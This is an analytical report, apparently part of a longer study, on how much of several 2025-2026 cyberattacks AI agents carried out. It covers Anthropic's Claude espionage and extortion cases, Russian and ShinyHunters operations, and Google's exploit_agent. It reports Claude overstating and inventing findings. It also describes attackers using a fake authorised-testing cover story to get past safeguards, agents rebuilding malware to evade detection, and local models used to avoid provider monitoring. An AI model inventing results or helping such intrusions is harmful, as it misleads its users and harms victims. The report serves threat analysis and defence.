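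### Claude's mistakes and the group's tools

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If some of that checking happened out of Anthropic's sight, humans did more of the work than the company estimated.

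It is unclear how many of the approval points existed because of these mistakes. Graham listed the need for human approval among the campaign's limitations, but Guru and colleagues interpret the human-directed data transfer as a sign that the operator wanted to keep control of consequential decisions. Both explanations could be right for different decisions. A more reliable model would need less checking, but an intelligence service would probably still want to choose which government to spy on.

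The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security professionals use to test networks. The code it wrote mostly connected those tools to Claude. Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, and most of the attempted intrusions failed. OpenAI's whole-attack condition for Critical requires novelty, so the campaign is not evidence that a model had met it. The implications for High are less clear, because Anthropic doesn't describe how well defended the victims were.

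### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published three months before Anthropic disclosed the espionage case, describes an operation, GTG-2002, in which a criminal also used Claude Code against live targets. It potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data instead of locking the victims' files, the usual method of ransomware gangs. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and occasionally went higher.

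Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped during live intrusions, disguised malware and organised the stolen data. It also studied victims' finances to suggest how much ransom to demand, wrote the ransom notes, and drew up "profit plans" that listed several ways to make money from each victim. The criminal gave Claude standing instructions that included preferred methods, rules for prioritising targets and a cover story about authorised security testing.

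Anthropic's description of who was in charge in the extortion case changed over the following months. In August it wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take. Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, when explaining why the espionage campaign was an escalation, Anthropic said that people had still been very much in the loop in the extortion case and had directed the operations.

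The two descriptions can be partly reconciled. A person who gives Claude an instruction every few minutes is directing the work, even if Claude then recommends which files to steal and how much to demand. The extortionist seems to have intervened more often than the spies did, but delegated some decisions that the spies kept for themselves. The espionage campaign was more autonomous if measured by the number of interventions, but may have been less autonomous if measured by the importance of the decisions people delegated.

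That comparison has to be tentative because Anthropic published no percentages or count of decisions for the extortion case and didn't say how often the criminal changed or rejected Claude's suggestions. Someone who reads a proposed ransom demand and sends it unchanged has still made a decision, though perhaps not a very independent one.

### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Security experts questioned the espionage report within days, mainly because they couldn't check it. Companies that report an intrusion usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic published none, so defenders couldn't tell whether the same campaign had hit them.

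The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts this with an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity, which did include indicators for another group with suspected links to China. Volexity also concluded that the group used language models, partly because some of the group's decisions made no sense. So investigators can find some evidence of AI use without the developer's logs, but they would struggle to count approval points that way.

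Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. Guru and colleagues have since added technical detail, including a count of the techniques the group used, and write that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. This detail makes the original account more specific but doesn't independently confirm it, because Guru and colleagues, who include Klein, work for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) publishes indicators for newer cases, so outsiders can check those cases more easily than the 2025 campaign.

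The campaign can look better corroborated than it is because so many people have repeated Anthropic's account. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, cites the same single source for every technique, apparently Anthropic's report. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) treats the campaign as proof that a language model, under supervision, is now the attacker, and also cites only Anthropic. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) more carefully called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

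The percentages were nearly as controversial. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure because Claude's errors needed manual correction. She described the operation as "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. That is fairly close to Anthropic's stage-by-stage account, and Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* nevertheless describes Anthropic as having reported "fully AI-orchestrated" attacks. Some critics were therefore arguing against a stronger claim than the company had made, though Anthropic contributed to the confusion by describing an attack without substantial human intervention.

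Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked which tasks the AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done anyway. If Claude starts a scanner, the scan may count towards its 80 to 90 percent, even though a person could have started it with one command. Claude could apparently also decide what to try next, which a scanner can't do, but Anthropic hasn't separated those decisions from the routine running of tools. Easterly also asked how often people had to intervene. The estimate of four to six critical decisions is only a partial answer because it leaves out smaller corrections.

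Commentators and Anthropic disagreed less about novelty than the tone of the debate suggested. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic agrees that the techniques weren't new. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks trivial but saw a real change in how the AI largely orchestrated them itself. Mitrokotsa thought that existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies.

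Later evidence favours Wilkes. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude changed its approach when it found unexpected systems, which a fixed script can't do. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same method had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated, and that free public software reproduced much of the scaffold.

Some experts doubted that Claude could have done the work. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. The scaffold probably explains much of what Claude did, since a specialised toolkit had made a very large difference in Anthropic's 2025 tests on simulated networks. Claude's many errors and the failure of most of the intrusions also fit the critics' experience of an unreliable model. The broader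 objection, that agents can't carry out multi-step attacks without human input, is now much harder to defend, because Anthropic's September 2026 report includes a large data theft in which AI agents performed nearly all of the work.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. Meta released open models, so it had an interest as well. Graham used the campaign before Congress to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. That makes it reasonable to be suspicious of the report's framing, especially its emphasis on autonomy and on being first. But the least flattering facts, such as the invented passwords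 and the two weeks it took to detect the campaign, also come from Anthropic, which could have left them out if it only wanted to advertise its model.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to notice them, and speculated that they wanted attention. Graham's explanation was that American models were better because export controls had limited China's access to chips. That explanation supported the policy he was recommending, but it could still be true. Anthropic's evidence for attributing the campaign to China includes the choice of targets, overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese groups, and working hours that matched a Chinese office day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. An impostor could copy the hours fairly easily, but the rest would be harder to fake. Klein said there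 was further evidence that he couldn't disclose. China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking.

The operators' skill and resources matter a great deal for judging uplift, though their identity makes little difference to how autonomous the campaign was. A well-funded group built the scaffold and checked Claude's output, so the campaign is only weak evidence of what a novice could have done with the same model. Anthropic predicted in November 2025 that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks of this kind. Its September 2026 report describes individuals running multi-victim campaigns that would have required several skilled operators a year earlier.

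## Russian espionage and data-theft extortion with Claude in 2026

Ten months after disclosing the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic published a report on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In two of these cases, a Russian spying operation and a series of data thefts for extortion, the attackers handed more of the work to Claude than the 2025 operators had. They used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Anthropic's strongest ones.

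Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. They can therefore show what some attackers have managed to delegate to Claude, but not how many attackers do so. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gives no broader figures on how much misuse it detects.

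### The Russian espionage operation

Anthropic calls the Russian group GTG-20006 and considers its activity consistent with that of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

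The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20. The confirmed thefts include email from at least eight organisations, the software kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

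Agents ran much of the group's phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving attackers access. They set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Anthropic writes that the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the "skills" the agents followed, which are reusable written instructions for doing a certain kind of task in Claude Code.

Agents also monitored whether security products recognised the group's malware, and rebuilt it when one did until the product no longer recognised it. Defenders used to gain time when they learned to detect a tool, because attackers had to pay someone to replace it. If agents can replace it cheaply, defenders gain much less time. Anthropic qualifies this conclusion with "at least in theory", and gives no figures for how often the rebuilt malware worked or how long a rebuild took. Despite the automation,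 Microsoft was tracking part of the campaign from early May 2026 and exposed it at the end of July.

What people did during the break-ins is harder to establish. Anthropic's remark about revising skills comes from its account of the phishing. Elsewhere it writes that Claude ran commands on victims' systems and moved through their networks "under the actor's direction", with a person making each targeting decision. It also lists scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied victims' cloud files with no human involvement. So the same group maintained a system for phishing, directed the agents during intrusions, and left routine collection to run by itself. A single autonomy rating for GTG-20006 would leave out at least one of these arrangements.

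Some outside evidence comes from Microsoft (2026), which investigated the part of the campaign in which the group took over hotel Wi-Fi networks to reach travellers' devices. Microsoft observed AI supporting "a significant portion" of the operations. It also found a control panel that supported several operators and let a person browse an infected computer's files, request a screenshot or issue commands one at a time. The panel shows that the group kept a way for people to work by hand, but not how much they used it.

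The Russian case is better corroborated than the 2025 campaign because a second company, Microsoft, saw the attacks from the victims' side. The corroboration is much stronger for the attacks themselves than for how the work was divided between the AI and humans. Microsoft did not quantify the AI's contribution, and its view of the AI's role may not be fully independent, since it thanked both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help.

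### From approving steps to maintaining a system

In the 2025 campaign, people approved the main stages of each attack. Each approval affected one stage of one attack, whereas revising a skill's instructions affects every later attack that uses them.

This makes the human contribution look smaller as an operation grows. If a person spends an hour a week revising instructions for agents that attack five organisations, that is 12 minutes of human work per organisation. If the agents attack 50, it is 72 seconds, though the person works just as long and has the same control over the agents' methods. An investigator who looked for human approval during any one attack might find none, because the person had made the relevant decisions days earlier.

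Maintenance still requires someone who understands the work well enough to notice when it is going badly and fix the instructions. The Russian group evidently had such people, while the extortionists often seem to have managed with less understanding.

### The ShinyHunters data thefts

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data on a large scale and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. The suspected affiliates used their own tools and methods, and Anthropic's most striking figures come from separate break-ins.

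In one case, an attacker started with a single stolen developer token and gained full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. (A token is data that a service accepts as proof of identity, so a thief may not need a password.) In another, the attackers broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

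The attacker in the second break-in took an average of about 62 sets of tokens an hour. Volume is a poor guide to what the agents could do, because once an attacker has reached a store of tokens, copying 2,000 of them takes little more judgement than copying 20. The three-hour case is probably more informative, because the attacker had to work out what the first token gave access to and how to get from there to full control. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long a skilled person would have needed or break the three hours into steps.

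The phrase "nearly all of the work" has the same weakness as the 2025 figure of "80 to 90 percent", because Anthropic doesn't say what it counted. It might refer to the whole operation against the software provider or only to the theft of the tokens.

Human operators gave Claude goals, such as using a certain credential or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. Claude then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran its own scripts, summarised its findings and continued until it was done. If an approach failed, the attackers told Claude to keep trying others, according to Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*.

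Anthropic writes that very often the operator may not have directly understood the victim's systems. This matters for any rule that depends on "meaningful" human oversight, because someone who can't follow what the agent is doing could approve every step and still have little influence on how the attack proceeds, except by stopping it. The 2025 operators at least checked Claude's findings before approving a break-in.

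A French-speaking operator built an automated system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials their developers had left inside, then used those credentials in most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to this person. The same operator ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records. The attackers who stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company put it on a public website to press for a ransom. One attacker claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two victims' bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting security flaws, while extorting the same companies.

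Some affiliates stole their victims' credentials for AI services and used them to run further attacks. One stolen key worked for roughly three weeks. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name, which makes it harder for an AI developer to trace the attacks to the people behind them.

### Who did what in four other cases

Anthropic also describes the division of labour in several less prominent cases. The fourth case below is a fraud that involved no hacking, but it has the most precise figures.

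| Case | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking spies | Searched for new flaws around the clock, scouted networks, collected public documents on a schedule | Developed the workflows, used their output, took part in intrusions |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Tested and attacked web applications without supervision | Set the scope for each target, sought payment for stolen data |
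| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist | Scouted targets, reviewed code, checked other models' findings | Directed the campaign and published stolen data |
| GTG-15001, a dating-app company in China | Ran about three in four of the profiles | Made live video calls and followed victims on social media |

The Chinese-speaking group came closest to maintaining a system that ran by itself. Its agents kept looking for flaws while the operators were away, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. OpenAI's zero-day condition for Critical covers this kind of work, but the evidence doesn't show that a model met the condition, because Anthropic calls the flaws "possible" and doesn't report their severity. The operators were more involved in the intrusions themselves. They concentrated their hands-on work on victims in China, although their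 agents also targeted foreign governments.

GTG-50020 shows how automation can spread a single attack across many targets. After finding an attack that worked on an AI company, the criminal adapted it slightly and repeated it against roughly 30 such companies in about four days. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but the criminal tried more than a dozen different approaches and never got it. An agent that can attack many companies with little supervision may still be unable to get past a good defence.

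The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, among them European political parties and media organisations. With Claude's help, the hacktivist also developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software and breached at least four sites with it. Anthropic nevertheless writes that no operation in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. Both statements can be true if the flaw was new but the kind of attack was familiar. A developer applying OpenAI's whole-attack condition would have to decide which kind of novelty counts.

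In the dating-app fraud, Claude ran more than 4,700 fake profiles that chatted with at least 25,000 real people over two weeks in April 2026. The company hired gig workers for what Claude couldn't do, mainly live video calls to persuade suspicious users that the service was genuine. The workers accounted for about 25 percent of the profiles but probably a much smaller share of the writing, because even when they sent messages, a smaller AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. They did nearly all the work that required a real face, and the fraud might well have collapsed without it.

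### Has the 2025 method spread to every class of attacker?

Anthropic claims that the operating model of the 2025 campaign "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". In its cyber cases, those classes are essentially state-linked spies, criminals and politically motivated individuals. It describes at least one example of each, so the claim is well supported in this narrow sense.

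However, one example is enough to put a whole class of attacker on the list, and the example for hacktivists is a single person. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable, which favours attackers who use AI in advanced ways. Even so, one Iranian attacker in the report used Claude to write and test malware but not to conduct live operations, and Anthropic says only that a "majority" of the cyber operations used AI to carry out or coordinate the attack.

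A broader sample suggests that the method was still uncommon in early 2026. Few of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used AI to move through a victim's network. The sample ends in March 2026, so it would not show a rapid spread in the following months.

The scaffold has probably spread more than the 2025 group's way of using it. By 2026, GTG-50020 and the hacktivist were using publicly available attack software that does much of what the scaffold did. Attackers no longer need a well-funded team to build a scaffold, which is a good reason to expect further spread.

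The people using these scaffolds differ widely in how much they delegate. Anthropic's examples range from attackers who consulted Claude as an engineering assistant to the ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50020 and the hacktivist, whose agents worked against several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. Even in those cases, Anthropic says, people generally kept control of what mattered most to them, including the choice of targets, how to make money from the results, and the review of the agents' findings.

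Anthropic adds that an attack's autonomy doesn't determine how much harm it does. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in the report. The company doesn't identify these operations, so the claim is hard to check. If it is right, a safeguard that applies only to highly autonomous attacks would miss some of the worst ones.

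Reducing the effort an attack takes may matter more than adding new abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". As Shao explains, skilled hackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because each attack took so much effort. When an attack takes little effort, companies with less to steal become worth robbing too. This throughput uplift could cause a great deal of damage even if no single attack is exceptional.

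All of this evidence depends on a company choosing to investigate its customers and publish the results. Martin reports that David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone rewards or requires it. Outsiders would then find it very hard to tell whether the method was still spreading.

### Does sophistication still show who is behind an attack?

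Anthropic says sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because a hacktivist, a criminal group and a state spy all ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Investigators have long treated sophisticated intrusions as a sign of a state and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals.

Two of those three are poor examples of newcomers catching up. Midnight Blizzard was a capable spying group long before it used Claude, and ShinyHunters already had a record of large thefts. The hacktivist is the best example, but Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled this person was beforehand.

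The Chinese-speaking group is also weaker evidence than some of the coverage suggests. CyberScoop and The Next Web attribute its work to two undergraduates, but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates. They were hardly novices, since Anthropic also says that one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

Attribution also remains possible. Anthropic used GTG-20006's working methods and choice of targets to link it to Russia. Microsoft relied on distinctive technical similarities to earlier Midnight Blizzard operations and on a similar choice of victims. These clues reflect an attacker's habits and interests, which don't depend on how advanced the attack is. The choice of victims may be especially durable evidence, since people, rather than AI, have mostly made that choice. Carelessness can also help investigators,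 as when the French-speaking ShinyHunters operator exposed the address of a server used in the thefts.

Anthropic doesn't apply its own conclusion consistently. Elsewhere in the report, it judges that a China-based user who researched foreign weapons with Claude had "state-grade tradecraft", based on the breadth and sophistication of the work. If a criminal with Claude can now look like a state hacker, a private researcher with Claude can presumably look like a state analyst.

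The claim is convincing as a warning against assuming that a skilled attack must come from a state. This uncertainty about the attacker makes it harder to apply thresholds that depend on who benefits from a model, such as Tier 2 in OpenAI's governance document. An incident responder who finds an advanced intrusion can no longer infer much about the size of the group responsible. Without knowing what that group could do before it used the model, the responder can't tell how much the model added.

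## Attacks that Google says ran without a human in the loop

In the attacks that Anthropic described, people generally kept control of the most important decisions, including the choice of targets. On 16 November 2026, Google reported that attackers had for the first time used AI "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". Google's statement covers only the steps up to the break-in, although some news coverage called this the first fully automated cyberattack. People still had to set up the system, and it is unclear who chose the victims or what happened after the AI got in.

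Google's accounts come from its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, and from Mandiant, its incident response unit. The company can therefore draw on investigations it carries out for victims as well as on misuse of its own models. In the November case, it also saw one of the attackers' servers.

### A credential theft in under six hours

Between April and June 2026, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to steal thousands of credentials belonging to others. Google published the case in the September 2026 edition of its quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Mandiant's investigators suspect the attacker wanted money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

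According to *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026), the attacker first compromised a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours. That total therefore does not include the time it took to break in.

The attacker built the scaffold from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The agents then ran the scans, dealt with errors and changed network addresses "without requiring continuous human input", according to CyberInsider. SiliconANGLE reports that this work ran without an operator. Only CyberInsider's description is consistent with someone checking in every half hour.

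This scaffold took far less effort to build than the 2025 espionage campaign's scaffold, which Klein called the hardest part of that system, but its job was also narrower. The 2025 agents had to explore unfamiliar networks and pick out documents an intelligence service would want, while these agents mostly repeated one kind of theft. Even so, an attacker who can build a working scaffold in an afternoon can build a new one for each campaign.

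The human share of the work is hard to estimate because the six hours include both preparation and attack. If the attacker spent four hours on the instructions and the agents ran alone for two, a person worked for two-thirds of the time. If the chatbot wrote most of the instructions, the person may have worked for less than an hour.

Google itself did not call the operation fully autonomous. It considered the agents' speed and independence important, but it considered the techniques familiar. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, predicted that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

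SiliconANGLE also reports that a suspected Chinese espionage group used Google's Gemini model to design a tool that would do the early work of an intrusion by itself. The group tried to build the tool but failed, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

### How exploit_agent turned fixes into attacks

The system in Google's November report was called exploit_agent. GTIG found it on a staging server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. Attackers use staging servers to prepare tools and store stolen data.

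When a software maker releases a fix, the changed code shows where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is still vulnerable, so attackers have long studied fixes. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that exploit_agent continuously studied fixes for popular web applications. When it identified a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and ran it automatically.

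"Vulnerability discovery" in Google's sentence therefore means working out a flaw that the maker had already found and fixed, which security specialists call an n-day. This is much easier than finding a zero-day, and GTIG believes attackers may get more out of AI this way, because the fix limits how much material the model has to examine.

OpenAI's second route to High, automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, fits exploit_agent better than the zero-day condition for Critical does. A flaw in a popular web application is useful in a real attack, and OpenAI's wording for High doesn't require the flaw to be new. The Critical condition requires exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, so exploit_agent is not evidence that any model meets it.

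Rapid n-day attacks also make it harder to define a hardened target. In August 2026, security researchers using language models produced working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, within a day of disclosure. A company that installs every update within a week is better run than most, but it would be vulnerable to an equally fast attacker for about six days. Meta's 2025 framework gives full patching as an example of good protection, but an evaluator would also need to know how quickly a target patches.

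### What the phrase covers

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that the AI ran the attack with no human involved at any stage. But the sentence he quotes from Google mentions only discovery and exploitation. Of the five stages of an intrusion, this clearly covers gaining access, but it does not clearly cover lateral movement or data theft.

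The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and keeping access, including one that removed rival attackers' tools. The operator was evidently prepared to go further after a break-in. But the presence of the scripts doesn't show whether they were used, or whether an agent or a person ran them.

A person had to obtain the keys (the codes that let a program use an AI company's models), choose the models and start the system. In the configuration file, a comment in Russian marked where to enter the keys with the words "right here, not in the chat". The wording sounds like a coding assistant talking to its user, so an AI may also have written some of exploit_agent, though this is a guess.

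*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the file described the keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the operator may have regarded the whole operation as a trial. The Russian comments are also the basis for attributing the system to Russian speakers, but Google did not name a group or a state.

It is less clear who chose the targets. Data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. A system that attacked every site running an outdated program would probably have found victims in many countries, so the concentration on French sites suggests that someone narrowed the search. A person could have done this with a single instruction and left exploit_agent to pick the individual sites. That would resemble the hypothetical case of the gang that told its agent to rob any online shop running a certain outdated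 program.

AI may have played a larger part in selecting victims in the PaperCut attacks. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that attackers used language models to compile target lists before a campaign against hundreds of organisations. Choosing the targets was probably not difficult, though. If the attackers aimed to hit everyone running a vulnerable program, they could build the list by searching for that program.

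### What Google has confirmed

Google considers at least some of the exploit_agent attacks successful. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior GTIG analyst, told Information Age that this was the first example her team had identified of an attacker automating everything from finding the flaw to gaining "unauthorised access to organisations". The stolen data on the server fits her account, but the operator also had tools for guessing passwords, so some of the data might have come from break-ins that didn't involve exploit_agent.

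Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, points out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. The success rate is therefore unknown. Getting into five websites would be impressive if the system had tried ten, but might be mostly luck if it had tried 50,000.

The success rate may be low. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. But an automated attacker can tolerate many failures because it can move on to the next website.

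Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the finding more carefully than most headlines did. He said Google had found a system meant to turn a published fix into "an attempted break-in", with nobody directing every move. Under this description, a person may still have watched the system or occasionally corrected it, and the attempts may have failed.

Google's publicity for the findings was bolder. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced them alongside a security product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. Google benefits if customers believe that only automated defences can keep up. The full report, the November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". That threshold is a milestone in attackers' behaviour, unrelated to the capability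 thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework.

Despite these gaps, Google's evidence of autonomy was better in one respect than Anthropic's in 2025. Anthropic estimated the human share of the work from the pace of requests and the pauses between them. Google could examine the attackers' scaffold and see that it launched exploits without anyone's approval. This is good evidence that the operator built no approval step into this part of the attack, although the operator could still have stopped the system at any time.

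### Commercial and local models in one system

The operator had connected exploit_agent to several frontier models and to models running on machines the operator controlled, so no AI company could see the whole operation.

A company that saw only the comparison of old and new versions of a program would have had little reason to close the account, because defenders also make such comparisons to find out what a fix changed. An operator could plausibly give the difficult analysis to a commercial model and leave anything that model would refuse to a local one, but it is unknown whether this operator did so.

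Other attackers seem to use local models to avoid being watched. GTIG suspects that UNC6508, a group it links to China, installed openly available models in victims' cloud systems, where commercial AI providers couldn't monitor its prompts and the victims paid for the computing.

Capability thresholds can miss the risk from a mixed system because a developer tests its own model, usually in its own scaffold. Suppose one company's model can work out a flaw from its fix but refuses to attack a real website, while a local model can run an exploit but can't write one. Each might pass its developer's tests, yet together they could do what exploit_agent did. To detect this, a developer would have to test its model alongside the best freely available ones.

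### Speed at the expense of stealth

Google writes that the attack frameworks it has seen "trade stealth for velocity". An agent free to try whatever might work sends a lot of traffic and leaves a lot of code behind, which makes it easier to detect. A careful human intruder would make fewer attempts and wait longer between them.

How much setting off an alarm harms the attacker depends on what the attacker wants. In one PaperCut break-in, the intruders gained administrative control of the victim's network within minutes, according to the security firm GreyNoise. If the victim's staff need an hour to respond, the alarm makes little difference to a thief, but it matters a great deal to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for the next year.

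The trade-off may also look stronger than it is, since investigators are more likely to find noisy attacks. GTIG found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server open. Attacks by a quiet, well-run system of the same kind might appear in the records as a series of ordinary break-ins. Google expects future attacks to involve fewer people and become stealthier as the tools and models improve.

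For now, the noise is a reason not to treat exploit_agent's success against websites as strong evidence that it could meet OpenAI's whole-attack condition. That condition concerns hardened targets, which normally have someone monitoring them. An agent that can break into a neglected website by itself may be caught within minutes on a network with an alert security team.

Many attackers can use free software designed for authorised security testing, which does some of the same work as exploit_agent, instead of building a similar tool themselves. Google saw one intruder use a framework called CAIRN during an attack on the US aerospace sector, and another use a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia. Google says these tools automate separate steps of an attack, a more modest claim than it makes for exploit_agent.

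### The attack on an internet provider

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes attacks that Microsoft investigated from the victims' side. In the main case, an intruder entered the servers of an unnamed internet provider. About seven minutes after the first recovered command, the intruder was querying customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes, the intruder had planted tools on three more servers to keep access to them.

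*Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft directly observed the intruder changing accounts, tools or routes after almost every kind of failure, and running several lines of work at once. When the hacked servers could not connect directly to the outside, the intruder found a workaround within minutes.

The evidence linking the attack to AI is a server that the hacked machines communicated with. It displayed the login page or control screen of CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform for authorised security testing. Microsoft concluded that the attacker controlled a copy of the platform, but added that this doesn't show "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities".

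That caution is justified. Over the following weeks, the attacker replaced CyberStrikeAI on the same server with a modified version of another framework, ARTEX. An investigator who first looked at the server after the switch might have attributed the attack to the wrong tool. ThreatBook, which had bought CyberStrikeAI in September, withdrew it in late November because criminals were abusing it, but this attacker had ARTEX as an alternative.

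ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) adds that Microsoft saw the same behaviour in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. This similarity is a reason to suspect similar tools, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy, because several people using the same software might also behave alike.

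### Inferring autonomy from traces

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, has also looked for signs of AI in attack records. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system. The agents used standard tools but left "distinct operational traces". Human hackers use the same tools, so investigators have to rely more on how an intruder uses them than on which ones they find.

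Each kind of trace supports a different conclusion:

| Evidence | Case | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design of the attackers' system | exploit_agent | No approval was needed before an exploit ran | Whether a person intervened anyway |
| Stolen data on the attackers' server | exploit_agent | The operator had real victims | Which tool got the data, and who ran it |
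| An AI platform on a server that hacked machines contacted | Internet provider | The attacker had agents available | Which actions the agents took |
| Great speed and parallel work | Internet provider | Software issued many of the commands | Whether it was an agent or ordinary scripts |
| Quick, varied responses to failure | Internet provider | Something interpreted the results and adapted | Whether a person helped to decide what came next |

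Speed is probably the most overrated of these, because the ordinary scripts ransomware gangs already used are faster than any language model. Adaptation is better evidence, because a script can respond only to problems its author foresaw. An intruder who is both fast and adaptable is therefore quite likely using an agent, and Microsoft's evidence from the internet provider fits that description well.

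Microsoft's seven-minute figure starts at the first recovered command, so it excludes any time the attacker spent beforehand studying the provider or preparing the agents. A person could have spent a week preparing the attack before letting it run for a quarter of an hour.

Human approval during the attack is even harder to detect. A person who spent ten seconds on each reply could approve 78 steps in 13 minutes, and the victim's records would look much the same as if nobody had approved them. The operator's own server might show whether someone did, but investigators rarely see it.

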